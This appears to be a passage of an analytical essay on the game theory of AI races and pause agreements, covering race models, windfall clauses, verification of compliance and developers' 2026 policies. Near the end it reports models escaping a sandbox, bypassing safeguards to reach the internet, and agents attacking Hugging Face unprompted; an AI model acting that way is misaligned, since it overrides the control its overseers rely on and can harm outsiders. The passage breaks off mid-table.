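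When any one of several people can act alone, the person who errs most in favour of acting decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer that finds it is the only one still willing to build therefore has some reason to think it has underestimated the danger.

Pooling the estimates would help a great deal. In the same example, the average of all five exceeds 10% in 81% of cases. But developers would have to report their estimates honestly, and one that wanted to race for other reasons could lower the average by reporting a low number.

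In Polborn's model, the developer that values winning most determines how strict all the developers can be. One reckless developer does more damage in this model because its careful rivals loosen their restrictions too.

With five developers and r = 3, the lowest risk they can sustain is 4.7% if each values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe (π = 0.1). If one developer's π is 0.5 instead, this minimum rises to 18%, even if π is below 0.1 for the other four.

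Polborn's developers differ in how much they want to win but agree about the danger. An optimist would have the same effect, as we can see by giving one developer its own estimate. Suppose all five have a π of 0.1, but one believes the risk at every level of restriction is half what the others think. It is tempted to loosen its restrictions until its own estimate of the risk reaches 4.7%, by which point the others put the risk at about 9.5%. They loosen theirs too, because staying strict would not protect them. (The figures for mixed groups extend Polborn's example and are not in his paper.)

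### If catastrophe is more or less costly

The pace of AI development that people prefer depends on more than their beliefs about risk. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development went more slowly. The same share preferred a faster pace. Some who see a serious danger must think the prize justifies the risk, or doubt that going slowly would make AI safer.

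The next table shows each developer's expected utility from a race, with p fixed at 10%, V at 1 and L at 0. A pause in which nobody builds has an expected utility of 0 for each developer.

| D/V | 2 race | 5 race | 10 race | One builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.60 |
| 9 | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
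| 99 | −9.45 | −9.72 | −9.81 | −9.00 |

Two developers would want a binding pause if a catastrophe was more than 4.5 times as bad as winning was good. That threshold falls to 1.8 times for five developers and 0.9 times for ten. However many developers there are, each would still want to break the pause unless a catastrophe was more than 9 times as bad as winning was good.

People disagree far more about D/V than about p. For people alive today, Bostrom's figures are a loss of 40 years of life against a gain of 1,360, a ratio of about 0.03. Compton's rule gives a ratio of more than 300,000.

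### Can the prize outweigh survival?

In Polborn's model, a developer with π = 1 considers the gain from winning as large as the loss from catastrophe, both compared with losing safely. Such a developer is indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between winning and the end of the world. Polborn expects almost everyone to refuse that gamble "for any size of prize". He accepts that people take small risks of death for money, as workers in dangerous jobs do, but this doesn't mean they would accept a 50% risk.

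Life extension is the most obvious exception, even if the gain is much smaller than the centuries Bostrom considers. Suppose a leader cares only about years lived and expects safe superintelligence to add 20 years to everyone's life. A leader with 40 years left would accept a risk of death of up to 20/60, or 33%, while one with 10 years left would accept up to 20/30, or 67%. Older leaders with these values should therefore be much readier to gamble than younger people who share them, including most of their employees and voters.

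For other decision-makers, who care about the whole future of humanity, the highest acceptable risk depends on how much superintelligence would improve that future, not on the future's size, though they often assume that size settles the question. If the future is worth F without superintelligence and g times as much with it, then V is (g − 1)F and D is F, so the threshold V/(V + D) is 1 − 1/g, which doesn't depend on F. The highest acceptable risk is 9% if superintelligence would improve the future by a tenth, and 90% if it would make the future ten times better.

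This compares building now with never building. If the alternative is a delay, V includes only the value lost by waiting, which is tiny compared with the value of a vast future. Someone who thinks a ten-year wait would lose a millionth of the future's value should wait if doing so lowers the risk by more than about one in a million. The prospect of a vast future is therefore a strong reason to delay, but it does little to support never building.

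### Does winning really take all?

The value of winning also depends on how much the loser keeps. Roussel and colleagues say that *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, raises important challenges to the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. One reason to doubt this assumption is that nuclear deterrents might survive even against ASI, a possibility Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss with Rendall in the paper on the triple risk.

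If the doubters are right, restraint becomes much easier in some models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, W measures how much better winning is than losing safely. With equal rivals and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable no matter how bad a catastrophe would be once W falls below 0.39, meaning the loser keeps more than 61% of the value of a safe win. At that point, racing for first place isn't worth a 15% chance of catastrophe, even if catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing.

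Someone who expects a decisive advantage can reply that even a modest chance of one matters. In the earlier example with V = 10, D = 30 and p = 50%, a developer needed 11% confidence that its rival would stop if the rival's safe win was worth 5 to the developer, and 73% if it was worth −100. Suppose the developer sees a 20% chance of the second case, in which the loser falls under the winner's control. The rival's safe win is then worth −16 to the developer on average, and the developer needs 39% confidence that the rival would stop. To remove this effect, doubters would have to show that domination is very unlikely.

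Sharing a market among several firms need not slow a race. Polborn points out that his Tullock contest formula can describe shares of the benefit as well as chances of winning all of it. A developer that cares about the average result values a 60% share of the market as much as a 60% chance of the whole. Its temptation to cut safety depends on how much extra a small lead brings, which is set by the exponent r in the formula. A market where five firms survive but customers leave any that fall slightly behind would still reward cutting safety.

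Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race stops once somebody builds ASI. If the losers can still build their own, winning is worth less and the danger lasts longer. This would make a joint halt more valuable and weaken the argument that a careful leader can protect everyone by finishing first.

### Sharing the prize by agreement

Developers can change the payoffs themselves by promising to share what they win. Suppose five developers agree to split any winnings equally, again with V = 1 and D = 9. A developer that broke a pause and succeeded would keep only 0.2, so breaking it would pay only if p were below 2.2%. Without sharing, it pays at any risk below 10%. Since 2.2% is also the level above which they all prefer a pause to a race, the range in which they want an agreement but would be tempted to break it disappears. (This calculation comes from no published model, and it assumes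 that the developer that broke the pause would still share.)

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI firms promise to give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds this promise to the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner of the race gives away a share τ of the prize. The parameter d measures how much firms dislike doing so, from 0 (donating is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (donating is as bad as a disaster).

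1. Every payoff shrinks by the factor 1 − τd, because part of the prize goes to causes that firms value less than their own profits. This affects winners and losers alike, so it doesn't change how much safety they choose.
2. Losing becomes less painful compared with winning, because everyone benefits equally from the donated part. Enmity, e, falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).
3. With lower enmity, firms take more precautions. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level rises from Δ/e to Δ divided by the new, lower enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

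The table uses the report's formulas for two firms with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, and sets d at 0.3.

| Share of prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 6% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

The firms do best by pledging the whole prize, because the gain in safety outweighs the lost profit. This holds as long as d is below 1 minus the payoff they would expect without a clause, which gives a limit of 0.42 here. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to 0.67. Firms would then pledge the whole prize even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

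A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want to join. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and e is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. If d is 0.3, a pledge of 68% is just enough to let it take every precaution. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the laggard's rises from 0.20 to 0.64. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause would give away winnings and get nothing in return.

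These results depend heavily on what firms know. Bova and colleagues focus on the case where capabilities are public and expect most of their findings to hold in other cases. But if each firm knows only its own capability, the benefit is smaller under the 2013 formulas. With μ at 2 and e at 0.5, the risk is 19% without a clause and falls only to about 8% as the pledge approaches 100%, because a firm that doesn't otherwise mind losing still wants to avoid losing to a weaker, more careless rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result for races partly decided by luck suggests that this remaining danger may disappear in a less decisive contest.

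The model also treats the prize as something firms can divide and hand over. That description fits profits fairly well but political or military power less well, so the clause would do little for a government that feared domination more than lost income.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits while a rival stays outside. They also argue that firms have little reason to withdraw as they learn who is ahead, because most would still prefer the clause to none. This argument applies only until a firm wins. By then the danger has passed, the winner would do better to keep the money, and it may have become powerful enough to obstruct any court that ordered it to pay.

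## Can an agreement hold when nobody can enforce it?

A winner strong enough to defy a court could also defy a treaty, so rivals who sign an agreement mostly have to rely on what they can do to each other. They can't respond to a broken promise if they deal with each other only once, but if they deal repeatedly, each can make its future restraint depend on what the other has done so far.

Suppose two developers face the payoffs from the opening example every year: 0 each if both hold back, 6 for racing alone and −3 each if both race. Each promises to hold back until the other races, and then to race for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 6 this year and loses 3 in every later year. If the contest has a chance δ of continuing from one year to the next, it will last δ/(1 − δ) more years on average, so the agreement holds if

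3δ/(1 − δ) > 6,

which means that δ must be above two thirds. At 90%, a developer that cheats can expect to lose 27 later, but at 50% it can expect to lose only 3. (A developer that cares less about later years needs a higher δ.)

This is a simple case of the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if they don't know when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues point out that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma collapses if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both race in it. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

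### If superintelligence ends the game

Some opponents of a pause argue that this logic can't apply to superintelligence, because whoever builds it first may become too powerful for anyone to punish. The AI would only need to be capable enough for the leader's advantage to keep growing until its rivals gave up. A developer might also cross this threshold in secret, whereas other states would know within minutes if a state used a nuclear weapon.

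Cooperation can survive in a contest that will eventually end. The agreement above holds because nobody knows which year will be the last, even though a contest with a 90% chance of continuing each year is certain to end one day. The stronger part of the objection is that a developer can choose to end the contest by winning it.

How much this matters depends on the chance z that a developer finishes before its rival can respond. With V = 10, L = −10, D = 30 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, a developer that succeeds in this gets an expected payoff of 6. If the rival responds in time, both race and each expects −3. A developer therefore gains by breaking the agreement if 6z > 3(1 − z), so the threat of retaliation deters it only when z is below one third.

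If the risk of catastrophe is above 25%, these payoffs give a stag hunt, so a dash isn't worth making even if it would go unpunished. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a treaty then strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, though giving them that assurance is the hard part. The end of the game is therefore a serious problem for agreements between developers who think the risk is moderate, but less so for those who think it is high.

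### RAND's repeated model

Abraham and colleagues analyze a repeated version of their model that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. With probability r, AGI does not arrive and the game continues. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs from the one-shot game.

In rounds without AGI, they earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. A country gets C if both are careful, F if it accelerates alone and G if both accelerate. (The RAND report writes p for r and D for G. C here has nothing to do with the cost of catastrophe.)

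Suppose first that each country picks one strategy and keeps it until AGI arrives.

1. Let u be a country's payoff when AGI arrives and v its interim return. The total value Q of its strategy satisfies Q = (1 − r)u + r(v + Q).
2. Solving this gives Q = u + v × r/(1 − r). The fraction r/(1 − r) is the average number of rounds before AGI, which is nine if r is 0.9 and one if r is 0.5.
3. If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates changes u by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and changes v by F − C.
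4. Restraint is therefore better if

**((1 − r)/r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.**

With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, as before, the term in square brackets is 0.6 and the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, the term is −1.4 and the one-shot game is a stag hunt. The table, which is not in the RAND report, shows what each case requires.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (r) | c = 1: restraint must earn more per round by at least | c = 3: acceleration may earn more per round by up to |
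|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.80 | 4.20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gets harder as AGI approaches, because developers have fewer rounds left to earn back what they give up by being careful. Restraint also has to be more profitable than acceleration in those rounds, which seems unlikely if faster development brings better products. In the stag hunt, restraint gets easier as AGI approaches, because the catastrophe is then close enough to outweigh the profits from a few rounds of acceleration.

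In the model, acceleration changes who is likely to build AGI first but not when it arrives. If acceleration brought AGI sooner, a country that accelerated would also cut short its interim returns, which could favour restraint.

### If countries can retaliate

The countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. A country that cheats then has a head start for only one round, after which its rival accelerates too. Rearranging RAND's condition, restraint holds if

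**c + [r²/(1 − r)](C − G) > (1 − r)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + r(F − C).**

The left side is what the cheating developer loses by starting a race: the shared cost c, and the difference between careful and accelerated returns in every later round. The right side is what it gains during its one-round head start.

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition becomes c > 1.6(1 − r), and at c = 1 restraint holds whenever r is above 0.375. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the threat works as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival responds. Without the threat, restraint would fail at every value of r.

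A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has cheated and to speed up in response. We can therefore turn the limit on r into a deadline for detection. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any month, the countries have about 19 months to catch a cheat. At 20% a month they have just over four months, and at 50% about six weeks. (These figures are calculated from RAND's payoffs, ignoring differences in interim returns.)

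Abraham and colleagues keep r fixed and leave a changing r to later work. If both countries know the date by which the race must end, the backward reasoning applies again. Suppose both know that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving this year and will otherwise certainly arrive next year. At c = 1, both will accelerate next year whatever happens now, so neither can deter the other with a threat, and both accelerate this year.

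At c = 3, the agreement need not collapse that way. Next year's game is a stag hunt, worth 6 to each country if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate. The countries can agree to be careful next year if both are careful this year, and to accelerate otherwise. That threat would deter a country from accelerating now unless it gained more than about 3.2 in extra interim return. (This example is not in the RAND report either.) A last round therefore makes an agreement collapse only if both sides would race in it even when they trusted each other.

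Real governments are also unsure when the last round will be, which helps an agreement hold. But if the punishment for cheating is permanent, one false accusation can end the agreement. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly accused the other of cheating, the agreement would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even though both had kept to it.

### How much of a head start can a cheat get?

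Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine an agreement enforced partly by the chips that run AI. Each chip would carry a processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block uses that the agreement forbids. In an appendix, they consider when two states would keep to such an agreement.

The value of continued cooperation is set at 1. Winning a race is worth U, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if there is a race, and b the chance that the first state to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Cheating pays if

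**U(1 − p)b > 1.**

The speed of detection determines b. If the other state notices the cheating at once, both start the race almost level and b is close to 0.5, but late detection gives the cheater a long lead and makes b much higher.

Aarne and Petrie take U = 1.5 and p = 10% as reasonable values, which makes the agreement stable if b is below 74%.

- **Fast detection:** if b is 55%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74. The state does better by cooperating, which is worth 1.
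- **Slow detection:** if b is 90%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.22, so the state cheats.

The logistic function from earlier gives a rough idea of how fast detection must be. Suppose the states start level and a cheat gains a week's lead for each week it goes unnoticed. With k at 0.1 per week, it takes about ten weeks to reach a 74% chance of winning. In a more decisive race, with k at 0.5, it takes two. If the risk of catastrophe were 30% instead of 10%, these limits would rise to 30 weeks and six weeks. (The calculation is not in the appendix.)

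The result is sensitive to U, as the authors acknowledge. The table shows the highest value of b at which the agreement is stable.

| Value of winning (U) | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | any | any |
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | any |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | any |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Two entries in the bottom row are below 50%, which means that even instant detection would not deter cheating. In those cases, each state would rather have an even race than the agreement, so the game is deadlock. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources as much as those it already has, and close to 1 for a state that mainly wanted to keep its position. Their value of 1.5 is a compromise between these. A government's ambitions could matter more than the quality of the inspections.

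Above a certain risk, the agreement is stable no matter how late cheating is discovered. The appendix gives this threshold as 1/U, but its own condition implies 1 − 1/U. At U = 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33% rather than 67%, so the agreement is stable in more cases than the printed formula implies.

Two simplifications have the opposite effect. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would presumably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%. The model also ignores that a state with a long lead could use part of it to improve safety, which would lower p and make cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model overstates the stability of very weak agreements for this reason.

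### Detecting cheating or preventing it

An agreement that physically blocks forbidden work may be less stable than one that only reveals it. If the chips only report what they do, a state that discovers cheating can respond immediately with all its own computing power. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that gets around the block can race while its rival's chips are still locked, which raises b. Aarne and Petrie expect this advantage to grow slowly if tampering means opening chips one by one. A software flaw that unlocked large numbers of chips at once would be much more dangerous.

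An agreement that relies on reporting lets both states keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so if it collapses, they can switch all of that power to dangerous work at once. The race that follows may be worse than one without any agreement. That prospect could discourage cheating, but a mistaken accusation would also do more harm.

Inspectors are better at catching large violations than small ones. If they thoroughly test one finished chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000, but about a 10% chance for a batch of 100. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a finished model might take only one.

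Compliance can also be hard to verify because permitted safety research and forbidden capability research can look alike from outside. Some critics conclude that no monitoring could ever verify a pause. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting things inspectors can count, such as advanced chips and large data centres. Such limits work only while dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, and better algorithms could reduce the amount it needs.

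Companies that can't inspect each other's chips could use outside evaluators instead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in a company, such as the research organisation METR, could report on models before their release, so that a rival notices a change of pace sooner. In their model, if a firm breaks an agreement to go no faster than safety research, it keeps its lead even after its rival starts racing. If safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, a firm that races unnoticed for a year ends up half a year's progress ahead of its rival.

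How much that lead matters depends on the danger. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 25% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 15%, and both firms discount the future at 15%. As in the earlier example, going slowly pays if the hazard is above 5% a year. At a hazard of 5.2%, the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within three months. The limit rises to 16 months at 6% and about nine years at 10%. (These values apply Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a firm that cheats, with a constant hazard.) Delays of a few months therefore threaten the agreement mainly when the firms barely want one. The limits are this long because a lead in the model raises profits gradually. If a lead could win the whole race, there would be much less time to detect cheating.

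### Why monitoring may have to improve during a pause

In the two-country game by Gan described earlier, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from advancing alone and 1.0 from mutual racing. If getting caught leads to a mutual race, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued dominance more than the model assumes, would succeed 68% of the time.

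The time available to detect cheating also shrinks as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later can catch up with the leader's frozen AI faster. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls towards zero.

If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project, they need about seven and a half months to reach a 32% chance of finding it. If catching up takes 12 months at the start of a pause, and this time halves every year, the inspectors become too slow after about eight months. With a 10% chance each month, they can keep up for about 21 months. A long pause therefore needs inspections that improve or a limit on the growth of computing power. Only the payoffs in this example come from Gan.

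A follower can overtake the leader during a pause and still lose the race. In Gan's main scenario, a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6, because it restarts with far more computing power. The payoffs in his game therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side builds such AI. The game no longer applies near the end of a pause, when a follower that started cheating couldn't catch up before the planned restart.

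### Sabotage and first strikes

A state that suspects its rival of cheating can attack the rival's programme as well as speed up its own. Root starts from the one-shot game of mutual sabotage described earlier and finds that three additions make relations between the United States and China less stable: repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs.

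Root's finding on repeated play seems to contradict the folk theorem, but repetition can have opposite effects. It gives each state a reason to protect future cooperation, but it also gives a state that expects years of rivalry more to gain from crippling its opponent early. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the states can still expect to cooperate.

Decisive weapons make a strike more tempting because a state has more to lose if its rival gets one first. Suppose an attack would do the attacking state 5 units of harm, counting the likely response, and would be certain to stop its rival's project. If the rival's dash for AGI would otherwise do the state 12 units of harm, the state should attack when it thinks such a dash is more than about 42% likely. If the dash would instead lead to defeat by a decisive weapon, with 50 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10%. (These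 numbers are illustrative and do not come from Root.) Better monitoring could calm a state with false suspicions, but it could also let a state know exactly when to attack.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the example, greater resilience would reduce the loss from defeat, and lowering that loss from 50 to 12 would do as much to prevent an attack as cutting the state's suspicion by three quarters.

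Root finds that accumulating risks from misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation. Risk also accumulates in the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each, so a single round is a deadlock. But each unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of not losing everything. Once the accumulated risk passes 13%, both would do better if they both played safe throughout, although the unsafe choice still yields more in every round.

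### Voluntary promises with penalties

In evolutionary game theory, players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out their best strategy in advance, as they do in the models discussed so far. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use this approach in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to study developers who may promise each other to be safe and face a penalty if they break the promise.

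They build on a race model from the same research group, *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers at a time compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

When the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, races fall into three zones depending on an unsafe developer's chance of disaster. The percentages are for s = 1.5.

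- **Below 1 − 1/s (33%):** two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and unsafe behaviour spreads.
- **Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) (33% to 78%):** two safe developers would do better, but unsafe behaviour still spreads.
- **Above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%):** safe behaviour spreads without any help.

These zones fit the games described earlier. The lowest is deadlock. By the model's payoffs, the middle zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67% and a stag hunt above that. The highest is also a stag hunt, but one in which a developer that has no idea what its rival will do is better off being safe. (Han and colleagues do not make this comparison.)

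Regulators would ideally punish unsafe behaviour only in the middle zone, but they may not know which zone they are in until the technology is in wide use. Han and colleagues find that strong, easily imposed penalties for everyone lead to what they call over-regulation, where developers act safely even in much of the lowest zone, though they would gain more there by taking risks.

Under their alternative, a commitment takes effect only if both developers agree to it, and only those who break it face a penalty. Developers can follow one of five strategies:

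- commit, and keep the promise;
- commit, keep the promise and punish a partner who doesn't;
- commit, but be unsafe anyway;
- refuse to commit, and be unsafe openly;
- refuse to commit, but be safe.

In simulations with 100 developers, those who copy others usually copy the more successful ones, and a few try a new strategy at random. At low risk, most end up openly unsafe. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers who commit and punish become dominant. At higher risk, most are safe without committing.

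Commitments spread in the middle zone because a developer that commits and punishes skips safety precautions when its rival refuses to commit, so an openly unsafe rival can't exploit it. When two developers both commit, they get the larger payoff from mutual safety, so others copy them.

The penalty has to slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. In the model, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher slows only from 1 to 0.7, it moves faster than the cheat. If punishing slows both equally, the punisher stops altogether and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient. The results are similar if an outside institution imposes the penalty, although a weaker penalty does less to promote safety in the middle zone.

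Competing companies might use such a scheme for ordinary product safety, but it is poorly suited to catastrophes because the model's disasters harm only the developer that took the risk. With s at 1.5, the model counts precautions as excessive whenever the chance of disaster is below 33%, which would be an absurd standard if the disaster could kill people outside the race. Developers' freedom to stay out prevents over-regulation in the model, but it would also let one reckless developer endanger everyone who had signed.

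The scheme also assumes that a partner always notices a broken promise by the next round. If a developer could finish the race before that, the penalty would come too late, however severe it was.

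## Do developers and states behave as the models predict?

Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so we can tell the games apart by what a developer does once it is sure its rival has stopped. The table gives the best response in each game when players choose only once.

| Game | If the rival races | If the rival credibly holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
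| Deadlock | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Race | Hold back |
| Chicken | Hold back | Race |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back |

How developers respond to their rivals can't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, because in both games each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do. Telling the two apart requires offering the developers a binding agreement, which they would sign in a prisoner's dilemma and refuse in deadlock.

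If a developer keeps racing after its rival pauses, this is weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma when the developer doubts the pause. Suppose an observer thinks a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are equally likely, and that a developer who believes the pause would keep racing 90% of the time in the first game and 30% of the time in the second. Seeing the developer keep racing then raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 75%. But a developer who doubts the pause might keep racing 80% of the time even in a stag hunt. If the rate in a prisoner's dilemma is still 90%, the same observation raises the probability only to 53%.

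A rival that matches a pause is hard to interpret too, because developers who deal with each other repeatedly may hold back in a prisoner's dilemma for fear of retaliation. If half of them would do so, a matched pause lowers the probability of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 42%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

### Anthropic's conditional promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the previous version, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes delays depend on the competition:

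- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all its leading competitors can make such an argument**, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is equally advanced. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

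The first commitment resembles the behavior of the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model, which can be careful because of its lead. The second matches the behavior of a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if the others do and continues if they don't. But Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about every competitor, so a single careless one releases it from the second commitment. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so is 41%.

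The policy is a statement of intent, and Anthropic can rewrite it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that this was always so, and that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The change also had a reason unrelated to rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. The new wording would also suit a company that simply wanted more freedom to compete.

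### Did rivals respond to each other?

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, when it appeared in July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

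Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the letter as a sign of a prisoner's dilemma. However, the signatories' complaint that slowing down alone would put any developer at a disadvantage is equally true of a stag hunt. The kind of tool they wanted would be better evidence of which game they are in, because developers in a stag hunt mainly need ways to check on one another, whereas those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties. But the letter's phrase "technical and governance tools" covers both.

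Some signatories may also have wanted a say in rules they expected anyway. The government had already intervened that summer. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

Developers came closest to matching each other's moves in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

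This looks like a stag hunt in which the players had been waiting for reassurance. But developers give up little by endorsing a slower pace, and evaluators alone don't slow anything down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals before Amodei's essay appeared. Both men may therefore have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

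Evaluators could still help rivals verify a future slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but the companies seem to have delivered less than they promised. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competition can thus weaken the arrangements meant to help competitors trust one another.

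Amodei offers another explanation for why companies copy each other's precautions, a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, some precautions benefit a company enough that it should adopt them whether or not its rivals do. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and the mechanism is more plausible for small precautions than for long delays.

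### Pauses that nobody matched

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models because an internal model had bypassed safeguards and gained internet access. OpenAI said the second pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, came next.

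Stopping while rivals continue is a mistake in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so these pauses need another explanation. The obvious one for OpenAI's pause is that a company whose model breaks out of its test environment risks lawsuits, lost customers and government action, even if no catastrophe follows. Most race models leave out these risks to the company itself.

Incidents don't explain Anthropic's delay so easily, since Amodei said it was proactive and did not follow a security incident, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. However, a short delay can be worthwhile even if nobody matches it, provided it makes the developer's own AI safer. The table uses the payoffs from the opening example (V = 10, L = −10, D = 30) and the logistic function with k at 0.1 per week. It shows how low a six-week delay must bring the developer's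 own catastrophe probability to be worthwhile, if the rival carries on at the old speed and the old level of risk. (The calculation comes from no published model.)

| Catastrophe probability without the delay | Developer level with its rival | Developer twelve weeks ahead |
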